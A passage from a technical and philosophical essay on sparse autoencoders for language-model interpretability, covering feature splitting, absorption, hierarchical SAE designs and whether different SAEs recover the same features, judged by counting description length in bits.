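|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting makes the description longer if A and B are independent, even though it lowers L0, but much shorter if they usually occur together. The two dictionaries give equally long descriptions when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, which is two and a half times the chance rate.

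This result depends on reporting each feature separately. With either dictionary, a code that reported the state of A and B jointly would take 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second. The third feature mainly records that A and B occur together, which a code that reports each feature separately could not otherwise record.

The formulas also leave out the strengths of active features. If each strength takes 7 bits to encode, and the strengths of A and B always have the same ratio, the combined feature saves 7 bits whenever both are present. In the independent case, this saves an average of 0.07 bits per token, more than the 0.016 bits that splitting adds. If the strengths vary separately, one direction can't reproduce both.

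### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) was the first paper to report a form of splitting that is harder to notice. It studied features in Gemma-2-2B that detect the first letter of a word. One seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that particular word was active instead.

The specific "short" feature had absorbed the general feature for S words. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that best identified S words (the S direction), about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as strong on that word, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting it made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's direction.

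Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, with more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They also reproduced it with artificial data made from four perpendicular directions. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one direction (the specific one) occurred only together with another (the general one), the SAE's feature for the general direction stopped firing whenever the specific one was present, and its feature for the specific direction became a mixture of the two.

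The standard training loss is lower when one combined feature replaces two that are active together. If two features at right angles both have strength 1, their total strength is 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty falls by 29%.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves more generally that, under the standard loss and with the best possible encoder, an optimal dictionary can't contain a feature that is active only when another is, unless the two have the same direction. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore can't coexist if "dog" is active on every Labrador. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 SAE and found no violations on the kind of text used in training, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. If an SAE has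 no general features, that is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks them.

### Nested features

Counting bits feature by feature also favours absorption. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' example of animals and birds, suppose that 10% of tokens concern an animal and 30% of those concern a bird.

| Description | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird" reported separately, both active on birds | 0.13 | 0.663 |
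| "Bird" and "animal other than a bird" reported separately | 0.10 | 0.560 |
| "Animal" reported first, then "bird" only if there is an animal | 0.13 | 0.557 |

Absorption turns the first description into the second and saves 0.10 bits per token. It always shortens this kind of description if the general feature is active on fewer than half the tokens, because a rarer feature takes fewer bits to report.

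The nested code in the last row is the shortest, but it saves only 0.003 bits (0.6%) compared with the second. Counting strengths would reverse the result, because the nested code has to send two strengths on birds, and at 7 bits each the extra one adds 0.21 bits per token.

Ayonrinde and colleagues state that the nested code is always shorter than the flat one. This is true when a general feature has one special case, but not when it has many. With 100 equally common kinds of animal and a feature for each, the flat code takes 1.141 bits per token. Adding a general "animal" feature raises this to 1.277 bits if the code still encodes each kind separately, but lowers it to 1.133 bits if the code specifies the kind in one step. So nesting saves very little here, and only if the code uses the fact that an animal belongs to just one kind.

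### Merging

A general feature can also replace its special cases altogether. *HiPACE* (2026) compares representing k active child features separately with using only the direction they share. If α measures how far each child differs from that direction and λ is the penalty per active feature, the shared direction becomes cheaper once λ exceeds

α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.28 with ten. Merging loses whatever distinguishes an apple from a pear, so it makes sense only if the error tolerance allows that loss.

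Grouping several directions into one feature preserves the differences between them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that an SAE must split a feature when the error must be low and the feature has more dimensions than the number of directions the SAE may activate at once. For example, if a feature can point anywhere in a plane and the squared error must stay below 1%, the SAE needs 32 directions when only one may be active, but only three when two can be active together. With the blocks that Fel and colleagues use, the group size that gives the shortest description shrinks as the dictionary grows.

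### Stitching SAEs together

Dorrell shows that splitting has no natural end under the standard loss. With enough features, the loss is lowest when each data point has its own feature, although points on the same ray from the SAE's offset can share one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues asked whether SAEs of some size nevertheless find basic units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down into simpler ones.

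"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. The comparison inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method called stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller SAE had been missing information. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and was now adding it twice. A feature usually improved the reconstruction if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE, and usually made it worse otherwise.

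The researchers then swapped in the similar features in groups, removing their counterparts from the smaller SAE. By adding new features and swapping similar ones, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. Both kinds of change reduced the error on average.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. So a small dictionary leaves out some of what a larger one contains as well as summarising it, though Bricken and colleagues' conjecture might suggest that it only summarises.

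The published figures for these SAEs allow a rough estimate of when a larger dictionary stops shortening the description. The last column assumes 7 bits for each feature's strength, equally common features, a code that ignores the order of the features, and normally distributed errors of equal size in every direction. It includes the bits for the errors but not for the dictionary.

| Features in the dictionary | L0 | Mean squared error | Bits saved per token compared with the smallest |
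|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 35 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 70 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 94 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 112 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 75 |

The description is shortest with 49,152 features. Going from 24,576 to 49,152 adds about 151 million bits to the dictionary but saves 18 bits per token, so the total description becomes shorter after about 8 million tokens. The SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens. Unlike the training loss, the bit count sets a limit on splitting. But the limit applies to the dictionary as a whole, so some features in the best dictionary may still be too narrow or too broad.

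### Features made of other features

Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on each input. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active on each input.

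Counting bits can favour a separate feature for each combination of colour and shape even when colour and shape are independent. If every input is a coloured shape and all nine combinations are equally common, the entropies add up to 5.51 bits for the six colour and shape features and 4.53 bits for the nine combination features. Coding each feature separately wastes bits because it ignores the fact that a shape has only one colour. A code that names the colour and then the shape takes 3.17 bits, as does one that names the combination.

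To break features down, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It had 2,304 features, with about four active for each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature for Android broke down into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

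Many parts also resembled features of an ordinary SAE with about 3,000 features. This is good evidence that large SAEs often combine what small ones represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the evidence that these combinations are nothing more than their parts is weaker.

The compression test also applies here. Sending a direction in full takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. Under the same assumptions about errors as before, sending its parts and the remaining error instead saves about 380 bits, but the meta-SAE's dictionary adds 288 bits per direction, so the net saving is only about 92 bits, or 1.5%.

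### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs try to keep general and specific features in one dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) put the features in a fixed order and trained the SAE to reconstruct each activation five times. The first reconstruction could use only the first 2,048 features, the second the first 6,144, and the last all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all five.

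Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including the name Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the general feature stopped firing on "Lily" because a more specific feature fired on it instead. In a Matryoshka SAE, a gap like this in an early feature would worsen the smaller reconstructions, which use only early features, so a later "Lily" feature couldn't repair them.

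On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 in the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE. It needed an average of one feature per letter rather than three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two concept-deletion tests, but this kind of test later failed Chanin's audit.

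The small loss of accuracy matters more when converted to bits. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 activations per token, so raising the unexplained variance from 28% to 30% adds roughly 115 bits per token if the errors are equally large in every direction. To make up for this, a code that uses the nesting would have to save nearly 3 bits on each of the 40 active features. It might, since knowing which general features are active narrows down the specific ones, but Bussmann and colleagues didn't count bits. Their results support using Matryoshka SAEs to remedy absorption but don't yet show that they compress better.

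*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, uses this method. However, a Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific features belong to which general one. Researchers often pair them by checking that the general feature is active whenever the specific one is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this check produces false pairs. The check matched a feature for words such as "today" and "morning" with one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was weakly active on the political words.

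Their alternative assigns each specific feature a parent during training and lets it fire only when the parent does. The loss also pushes both features to help reconstruct the specific concept. On GPT-2, this Tree SAE was about as good as a Matryoshka SAE at avoiding absorption and splitting, and it reconstructed activations better. It also had more dead features than other SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead looks for features step by step in whatever the earlier ones have left unexplained. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, this method reconstructed activations best but did worse than an ordinary top-k SAE on absorption and splitting.

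*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these designs on images and found that absorption still damaged the hierarchies. It also describes a softer form of absorption, in which the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens. A check that records only whether features are on or off would miss this form.

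### Whether a feature and its special cases can both be real

If what exists depends on scale, as Ladyman and Ross hold for things like gases, the general P feature and the narrower ones could all be real at different levels of detail. The general feature may save more bits than it takes to describe when the tolerance is loose, but the narrower ones may do better when it is tight.

Suñé and Martínez's definition also allows both the general feature and the narrower ones, because the narrower features as a set are more complex than the general one and so can't displace it.

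The analogy with gases is imperfect because researchers choose the size of a dictionary, but nobody chooses the scale at which a gas obeys Boyle's law. The case that a general feature is real is therefore stronger if the feature supports predictions of its own. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "the" in mathematical writing that made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In a larger dictionary, a narrower feature for "the" in writing about machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". Both features support predictions, but the first does so over a wider range of text.

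A feature for "starts with S, except for 'short'" is a weaker candidate for a real pattern than the regularity that covers every S word, even though no single feature in that SAE matches the full regularity. The exception depends on which other features the dictionary happens to contain, and Chanin and colleagues' experiments showed that the model uses the S direction on "short" as well.

"Blue square" may be no more real than a trout-turkey if everything that follows from the combination already follows from "blue" and "square" separately. "Einstein" is more promising, since relativity comes up far more often in texts about Einstein than in texts about other famous German scientists. One could test this by replacing the Einstein direction with the sum of its parts from the meta-SAE and checking whether the model still predicts "relativity" where it did before. If it doesn't, the feature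 contains information missing from its parts.

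## Testing whether only one decomposition compresses best

A dictionary with six features for colours and shapes can describe the same inputs as one with nine features for their combinations, and under a suitable code both take the same number of bits. Such ties matter to the dispute between realists and instrumentalists because, if features exist before anyone looks for them, one might hope that only one dictionary, or at least one family of equivalent dictionaries, would give the shortest description. Dennett thought there might be no single best way to attribute beliefs.

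### Two interpretations of Ella

In Dennett's example, two bettors, Brown and Jones, each have an interpretation of what a woman called Ella believes, wants and intends. Their interpretations mostly agree, and both predict her behaviour reliably. But Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

If Ella does kill herself, Dennett doesn't think this shows that Brown was right about her all along. Jones can treat the event as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster, because both men expected some errors. If each of them wins some of the disagreements, and there is no pattern in who wins, neither can use the results to improve his account. A close look at Ella's brain in the last seconds would favour Brown, but both men had agreed to ignore such details for the sake of practical prediction. Dennett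 doesn't accept every interpretation, though. An account fails if its defenders need increasingly strange excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

Davidson's comparison with temperature scales allows much less disagreement. A short formula converts any Fahrenheit reading to Celsius, so the choice of scale doesn't change whether someone expects a pond to freeze. Two dictionaries of features could be translations of each other, like the two scales, or rivals, like Brown's and Jones's accounts.

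Dennett's case can be extended by counting bits. Suppose that Brown and Jones each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, that each is wrong 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Listing the errors of either account takes about 469 bits. With both accounts, specifying what Ella did takes about 258 bits, because the accounts agree on about 820 predictions, of which about ten are wrong, and each of the roughly 180 disagreements takes one bit to settle. With enough data, the saving of 211 bits per 1,000 predictions exceeds the length of the second account, so using both gives a shorter description than using either alone.

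Combining the two accounts doesn't predict what Ella will do any better, because whenever they disagree, the choice between them is random. A bettor who had both, though, would know to avoid betting in those cases. This supports Dennett's view that both patterns are real, but it doesn't settle which account gives Ella's true beliefs.

### Whether every pattern is real

McAllister goes further than Dennett, claiming that if any pattern is real, all of them are. He says a test for separating real patterns from spurious ones must not presuppose which structures the world contains or depend on human choices, such as a rule that real patterns have less than 10% noise. He argues that neither prediction nor compression can supply such a test.

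He objects to prediction because a pattern that seems to fail in new data is still there, with more noise. If a pattern had 10% noise in the old data and has 30% in the new, we have learned something about the noise, and it would be arbitrary to say that the pattern has stopped being real. He also imagines a final data set containing every observation that science will ever make. It would contain every possible pattern at some noise level, and the order in which people made the observations would not matter.

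However, the noise level at which a pattern stops saving bits isn't arbitrary. Take 1,000 frames of random dots and propose an exact copy of the first frame as a pattern. It has no noise in the first frame but gets about half of the dots wrong in every other frame. Stating the pattern takes 900 bits, and it saves 900 bits only on the first frame, so there is no net saving, even if all the frames are available from the start. Bar code with 25% noise saves about 170 bits on every frame, and its rule takes 40 bits to state once.

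McAllister objects to the compression test with an imagined experiment in which some structure in the world causes a pattern P, while nothing causes another pattern, Q. At first P gives the shortest description of the data. He then changes the other causes until Q, the spurious pattern, accounts for more of the variation and gives the shortest description. But Dennett requires only that a pattern give a shorter description than the bit map, so P could pass Dennett's test both times. And if someone arranges the causes so that Q appears in the data, Q has a cause after all. McAllister is right that noise can hide a pattern whose cause is still operating, as it does in Dennett's frame F, so a failed compression test doesn't show that the cause is absent.

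McAllister's positive argument is that the world causes the whole of any data set and must therefore cause every part of it. This doesn't follow for parts that merely add up to the whole. A sea level of 5 metres equals 1,005 metres minus 1,000 metres, but nothing in the ocean produces the 1,005. If we pick an arbitrary pattern, the remainder has to cancel the pattern's errors.

He also gives the example of the dark lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere adds to starlight. Astronomers studying stars ignored these lines as noise, but a later researcher treated them as a pattern and used them to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. But ozone absorbs the same wavelengths every time, so these lines would presumably pass a compression test too. Suñé and Martínez point out that lossless compression of photographs and sound recordings is hard to reconcile with McAllister's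 earlier claim that empirical data can't be compressed.

The same replies apply to features. One could call any direction in activation space a feature and the rest of the activation a remainder. In the earlier GPT-2 example, an arbitrary direction removes about 0.13% of the squared error, but a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 has to remove at least 3.3% to save bits. The compression test therefore rejects almost all of the infinitely many candidates, though it may still accept more than one complete dictionary.

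### Changing the language

A Python interpreter written in JavaScript can run any Python program, so switching from Python to JavaScript lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the interpreter. If an interpreter takes 100,000 bits in either direction, switching languages can change the difference in length between two descriptions by up to 200,000 bits. A dictionary that gives a shorter description by less than this might give a longer one in the other language.

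With enough data, the choice of description language hardly matters for whole dictionaries. A dictionary that saves one bit per token is ahead by 200,000 bits after 200,000 tokens. The choice matters a great deal for single features. A feature that fires 1,000 times and saves 8 bits each time saves 8,000 bits, but describing its direction takes 6,144 bits, so the net saving is 1,856 bits. No theorem guarantees that a saving this small would remain in a different language.

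In the worst case, the language could have one of the dictionaries built in. For an SAE with 25,000 features on GPT-2, this would give that dictionary an advantage of about 154 million bits. Suñé and Martínez accept Petersen's solution, which is to use a very small reference machine. For features, researchers must at least choose the code before training the SAEs.

A further problem with practical codes is that changing the code can change the length of every token's description. Suppose two dictionaries leave the same error, but one has 16,384 features with 40 active per token and the other has 1,024 features with 50 active per token.

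| Bits per strength | 40 of 16,384 features | 50 of 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 × (14 + 7) = 840 | 50 × (10 + 7) = 850 |
| 3 | 40 × (14 + 3) = 680 | 50 × (10 + 3) = 650 |

The larger dictionary compresses better with 7-bit strengths, and the smaller one compresses better with 3-bit strengths. More data won't resolve this disagreement, because both margins grow with the number of tokens. The theorem about interpreters doesn't rule it out either, since the theorem concerns the shortest of all programs and these are two particular codes. A claim that one dictionary compresses best is therefore convincing only if it holds under every reasonable choice of precision and code.

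### Relabelling the features

Sometimes one dictionary compresses better than another solely because of how the code treats features. Suppose that every combination of feature strengths in one dictionary corresponds to exactly one combination in the other. Matching combinations then occur equally often, and entropy depends only on these frequencies, so a code that reports all the features jointly takes the same number of bits with either dictionary. This holds when strengths are rounded to fixed levels, and it doesn't count the bits needed to state the dictionaries.

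In the earlier example of features A and B, which occur together on 8% of tokens, a joint code is equally long whether the dictionary has two features or three. Coding each feature separately adds 0.258 bits per token with two features but only 0.005 with three. This excess measures how much information the features carry about one another, so separate coding is shortest for the dictionary whose features are closest to independent.

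Ayonrinde and colleagues adopted separate coding because people want to understand features one at a time, but one can also defend the preference for independent features on the grounds that their independence is a fact about the data. A realist could add that things with separate causes tend to vary independently, so a dictionary of independent features is more likely to match the causes. This is a reason to prefer one dictionary, but it relies on more than counting bits.

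A fully joint code is also impractical. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 active features out of 16,384, and no data set is large enough to estimate how often each combination occurs, so every practical code has to assume something about which features are independent.

### When sparse codes are unique

Sparsity by itself rules out many alternative descriptions. If features 1 and 2 are seldom active together, most activations lie along one direction or the other. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees would still allow exact reconstruction, but nearly every activation would then take two features to describe instead of one. Mathematicians have worked out when sparsity leaves only one possible dictionary.

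Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt one such theorem. Its first requirement, called the spark condition, is that no two different sets of strengths, each with at most k active features, give the same activation. The three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart, satisfy this condition for k = 1 but fail it for k = 2 if strengths can be negative, because d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction with at most k features, and a set of examples that covers the possible combinations well enough. If two dictionaries meet these conditions on the same data, they are identical except for the order and scale of their features.

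The theorem's guarantee applies with k × C² examples, where C is the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For 64 active features out of 16,384, this is about 10³⁶³ examples, while SAE training typically uses around 10⁹ tokens. Fewer examples can be enough, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than a minimum. In a test with 16 true features and three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples, but Song and colleagues used 50,000 and still recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97.

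They argue that training a top-k SAE pushes it towards meeting the conditions. If the encoder always recovered the exact strengths that the decoder had turned into an activation, two different sets of strengths could never give the same activation, because the encoder would have to return both. But ordinary encoders often fail to recover the strengths. In the three-direction example, the simple encoder found the right pair of features, but at only half their true strength. Real SAEs also leave substantial errors, whereas the theorem assumes none.

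Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version that allows for error. They also prove that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. Take two directions at right angles and two more in the same plane. Any point in the plane is a sum of multiples of the first pair and also of the second, so two encoders could use the same dictionary, reconstruct every activation equally well and still report different features. To rule this out, the theorem requires that:

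- both SAEs have a low error on almost all inputs;
- the features active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly at right angles;
- the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, so that for every feature some pairs of inputs share that feature and no other;
- the strengths of features that are active together vary enough in every direction.

Under these conditions, any two SAEs have nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from order and sign, and the differences vanish as the error goes to zero. When the researchers checked their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak. They repaired the proof by using a stronger assumption.

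Real activations probably violate some of these conditions. If "Labrador" is active only when "dog" is, then two texts that share "Labrador" also share "dog", which breaks the condition on combinations. An SAE can avoid this problem through absorption, by leaving "dog" inactive on Labradors. Its dictionary might then be reproducible without matching the features the network uses. Nelson and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the true features. In an SAE for the language model Pythia-160M, the features were also further from right angles than random directions would be (0.18 on the researchers' measure, compared with about 0.10).

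They tested the theory by training two kinds of SAE from different random starts. One was an ordinary top-k SAE with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. The other allowed features to have negative strengths, penalised features that were far from right angles to each other, and had a more powerful encoder. The overlap in the table is the share of features active in either SAE that were active in both.

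| Activations | SAE | Squared error | Average similarity of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent directions | Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.61 | 11% |
| Artificial, independent directions | Modified | 0.001 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Pythia-160M | Modified | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

On artificial data, the modified SAEs agreed almost perfectly. On the language model, they reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs but agreed slightly less with one another. Both kinds used 40 active features, so the lower error shortens the description by about 64 bits per token, or 24 after counting the extra bit needed for the sign of each strength. The SAEs that gave the shorter description were therefore slightly less reproducible. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck before it reaches the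 best solution, but say that SAEs of this size may also be too small for the data.

There is other evidence that SAEs can miss a solution that exists. Klindt and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If the dictionary is known, recovery is likely when the number of dimensions is larger than about K log(N/K), for K active features out of N. With 65 active features out of 25,000, that requires about 390 dimensions, and GPT-2 has 768. The rule omits a constant factor, so this is only a rough check. But Klindt and colleagues also cite a proof that the simple encoder of an SAE can't achieve the best possible recovery, which they think may explain why SAEs often disagree. So disagreement between SAEs doesn't prove that several dictionaries are equally good.

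### SAEs from different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

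Only 42% of features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The proportion of features without a partner fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no partner in the other eight. Agreement fell as the dictionary grew or more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. Some features without a partner were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

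Song and colleagues reported a consistency of 0.80 for top-k SAEs on the same language model. This is compatible with the result above, because 0.80 is the average similarity of all matched pairs, not the share of features that match. If three quarters of the features matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2, the average would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half as large, studied a different part of the network and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Together, the results suggest that careful training can raise agreement without making it complete.

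Rarer features agreed less, with average similarity falling from 0.96 for the most frequently active features to 0.51 for the rarest. However, the rarest group had only 127 of the roughly 16,000 features, and most of the disagreement came from features of middling frequency, whose average similarity was 0.84. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of matched features' written descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average rating was 8.3 for the group of pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for the group with the least similar.

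Song and colleagues also used artificial data to show that SAEs can disagree even when there is a right answer. They trained SAEs with 160 features on data made from 80 true directions. Each SAE matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but the SAEs matched one another at only 0.77. Each SAE had twice as many features as it needed, and different runs placed the spare ones differently.

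Stability also depends on the type of SAE, though studies disagree about which type is most stable. Song and colleagues found top-k SAEs the most consistent, while Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among SAEs of the original type. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the original type's features on GPT-2 reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, but these SAEs left 17% of the variance unexplained. Top-k SAEs with about as many active features left 11% unexplained, but only 52% of their features were this stable. A more stable SAE can therefore give a longer description. Part of the disagreement between studies may be due to rare features, because Song and colleagues' SAEs of the original type had more of them, which lowered their average consistency.

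Agreement depended strongly on L0 in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). After a billion tokens of training, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Six statistics from a single SAE could predict which features were stable. Together they ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

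Longer training doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell to about 8% after 10 billion tokens and then seemed to level off. But when they trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, while many features still had convincing descriptions. Reproducibility therefore distinguishes trained from random networks better than having convincing descriptions does.

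High agreement can also be an artifact if the SAEs share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, which may explain why other researchers could match features so well between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs, which are constrained to build their directions from data points, were more stable because they shared a starting point, not because of the constraint. The paper's own method, aligned training, made SAEs from different random starts more similar.

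### Telling translations from rivals

Low similarity between features doesn't show whether two dictionaries are translations of each other or rival decompositions. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve the equations of physics, where SAEs from different random starts had an average similarity of only about 0.35. It describes them as different but equally valid decompositions. That may be right, but matching directions isn't enough to establish it. One also has to compare how well the SAEs compress and check whether one can be turned into the other.

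Gerasimov and colleagues provide evidence that many unstable features are partly translations. They made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs nearly always recovered the other 80 features. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. The plane itself reappeared much more reliably. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features of one SAE occupied much the same region of activation space as those of another.

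Translating one SAE's features into another's takes few bits if both sets lie in the same small subspace. Suppose two SAEs each have ten features in the same plane of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space. Sending ten new directions in full takes 61,440 bits at 8 bits per number, but only 160 bits if the receiver already knows the plane, because each direction then takes two numbers. In the real SAEs, however, the unstable features spread over roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, so knowing this region would save only about 40% of the bits for each direction. The GPT-2 features are therefore much further from being simple translations than the artificial ones are.

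Treating larger units as features may avoid some of the ambiguity, because if a whole plane or sphere is the feature, it doesn't matter which directions an SAE uses to describe it. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) used artificial data containing known shapes to train ten SAEs that group directions into blocks. A single block nearly always recovered each line segment, sphere, helix and torus, whatever the random start. Recovery of other shapes varied from run to run, especially for shapes that tended to split across several blocks.

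These studies compared directions and did not count bits. A test of whether one decomposition compresses best could combine the two:

1. Fix the text, the precision, the code and the size of the dictionary. Train several SAEs from different random starts, and do the same on a randomised copy of the network.
2. Measure each SAE's total description length on new text, including the errors and the dictionary. Repeat this with other reasonable codes, and set aside any SAE that is clearly longer under all of them.
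3. Match the features of the remaining SAEs one to one. Following Paulo and Belrose, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a match only if the encoder and decoder agree on it and both similarities exceed 0.7. Check also that matched features are active on the same tokens, since Nelson and colleagues found that similar dictionaries can give quite different active features.
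4. For the features without a match, look for a short program that converts the strengths in one SAE into the strengths in the other, and count the bits for the program and for any mistakes it makes.
5. If there is no short translation, combine the two dictionaries and measure the description length again.

Exact ties will be rare in the second step. If one SAE leaves 10.8% of GPT-2's variance unexplained and another leaves 10.9%, the difference is about 5 bits per token. Over a billion tokens this adds up to 5 billion bits, far more than the dictionary takes, so one SAE would win by a huge margin. But a small change to the code could easily reverse the difference, so it makes more sense to treat such SAEs as tied.

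The program in the fourth step has to be short, because a long one always exists. The long one rebuilds the exact activation from one SAE's strengths and errors, then runs the other SAE's encoder on it. For an SAE with 25,000 features, that encoder takes about 154 million bits, as many as the dictionary itself, so this saves nothing. If the two SAEs differ only in the order of their features, the translation takes about 329,000 bits, or 0.2% as many. The errors also have to stay out of the translation. Two SAEs can have the same total error but differ in which part of the activation they leave as error, much as Brown and Jones disagree about which of Ella's actions are noise.

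In the last step, a combined dictionary might give a shorter description than either SAE, as it does with the two accounts of Ella. That would mean each SAE had missed something the other found. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar. They pooled features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used selected features to initialize new SAEs of the original size. After brief further training, SAEs initialized with the most reproducible features explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones, while those initialized with the least reproducible features did much worse. This suggests that the least reproducible features don't form an alternative dictionary that compresses equally well, though some of them may still be useful additions.

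If two dictionaries still tie, and neither a short translation nor a combination resolves the difference, they are like Brown's and Jones's accounts. One could then test interventions on the network whose effects the two dictionaries predict differently. Each dictionary will get some cases wrong, so a single success would not decide between them, but a consistent advantage over many interventions would. If neither has such an advantage, Dennett would count the features of both dictionaries as real.

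## When the shortest description is not the most readable

If two dictionaries compress the activations equally well, most researchers would choose the one they can read more easily. Legibility, or how easily a person can understand and correctly use a description of a feature, is a separate requirement from compression, though work on SAEs often treats the two as one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but usually no easier to understand. The same is true of the shortest description of a network's activations, which is the text together with the weights. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) observe in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have the exact program a network runs but don't regard having it as understanding the network.

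### Four combinations

A direction in activation space can meet both demands, either one or neither.

| | Easy to put into words | Hard to put into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens the description | The Arabic-script feature | A pair of features along the main direction of variance |
| Doesn't shorten it | A weak direction for a known concept | A neuron that responds to unrelated things |

The Arabic-script feature probably shortens the description of any text with enough Arabic in it, though nobody has published a bit count for it.

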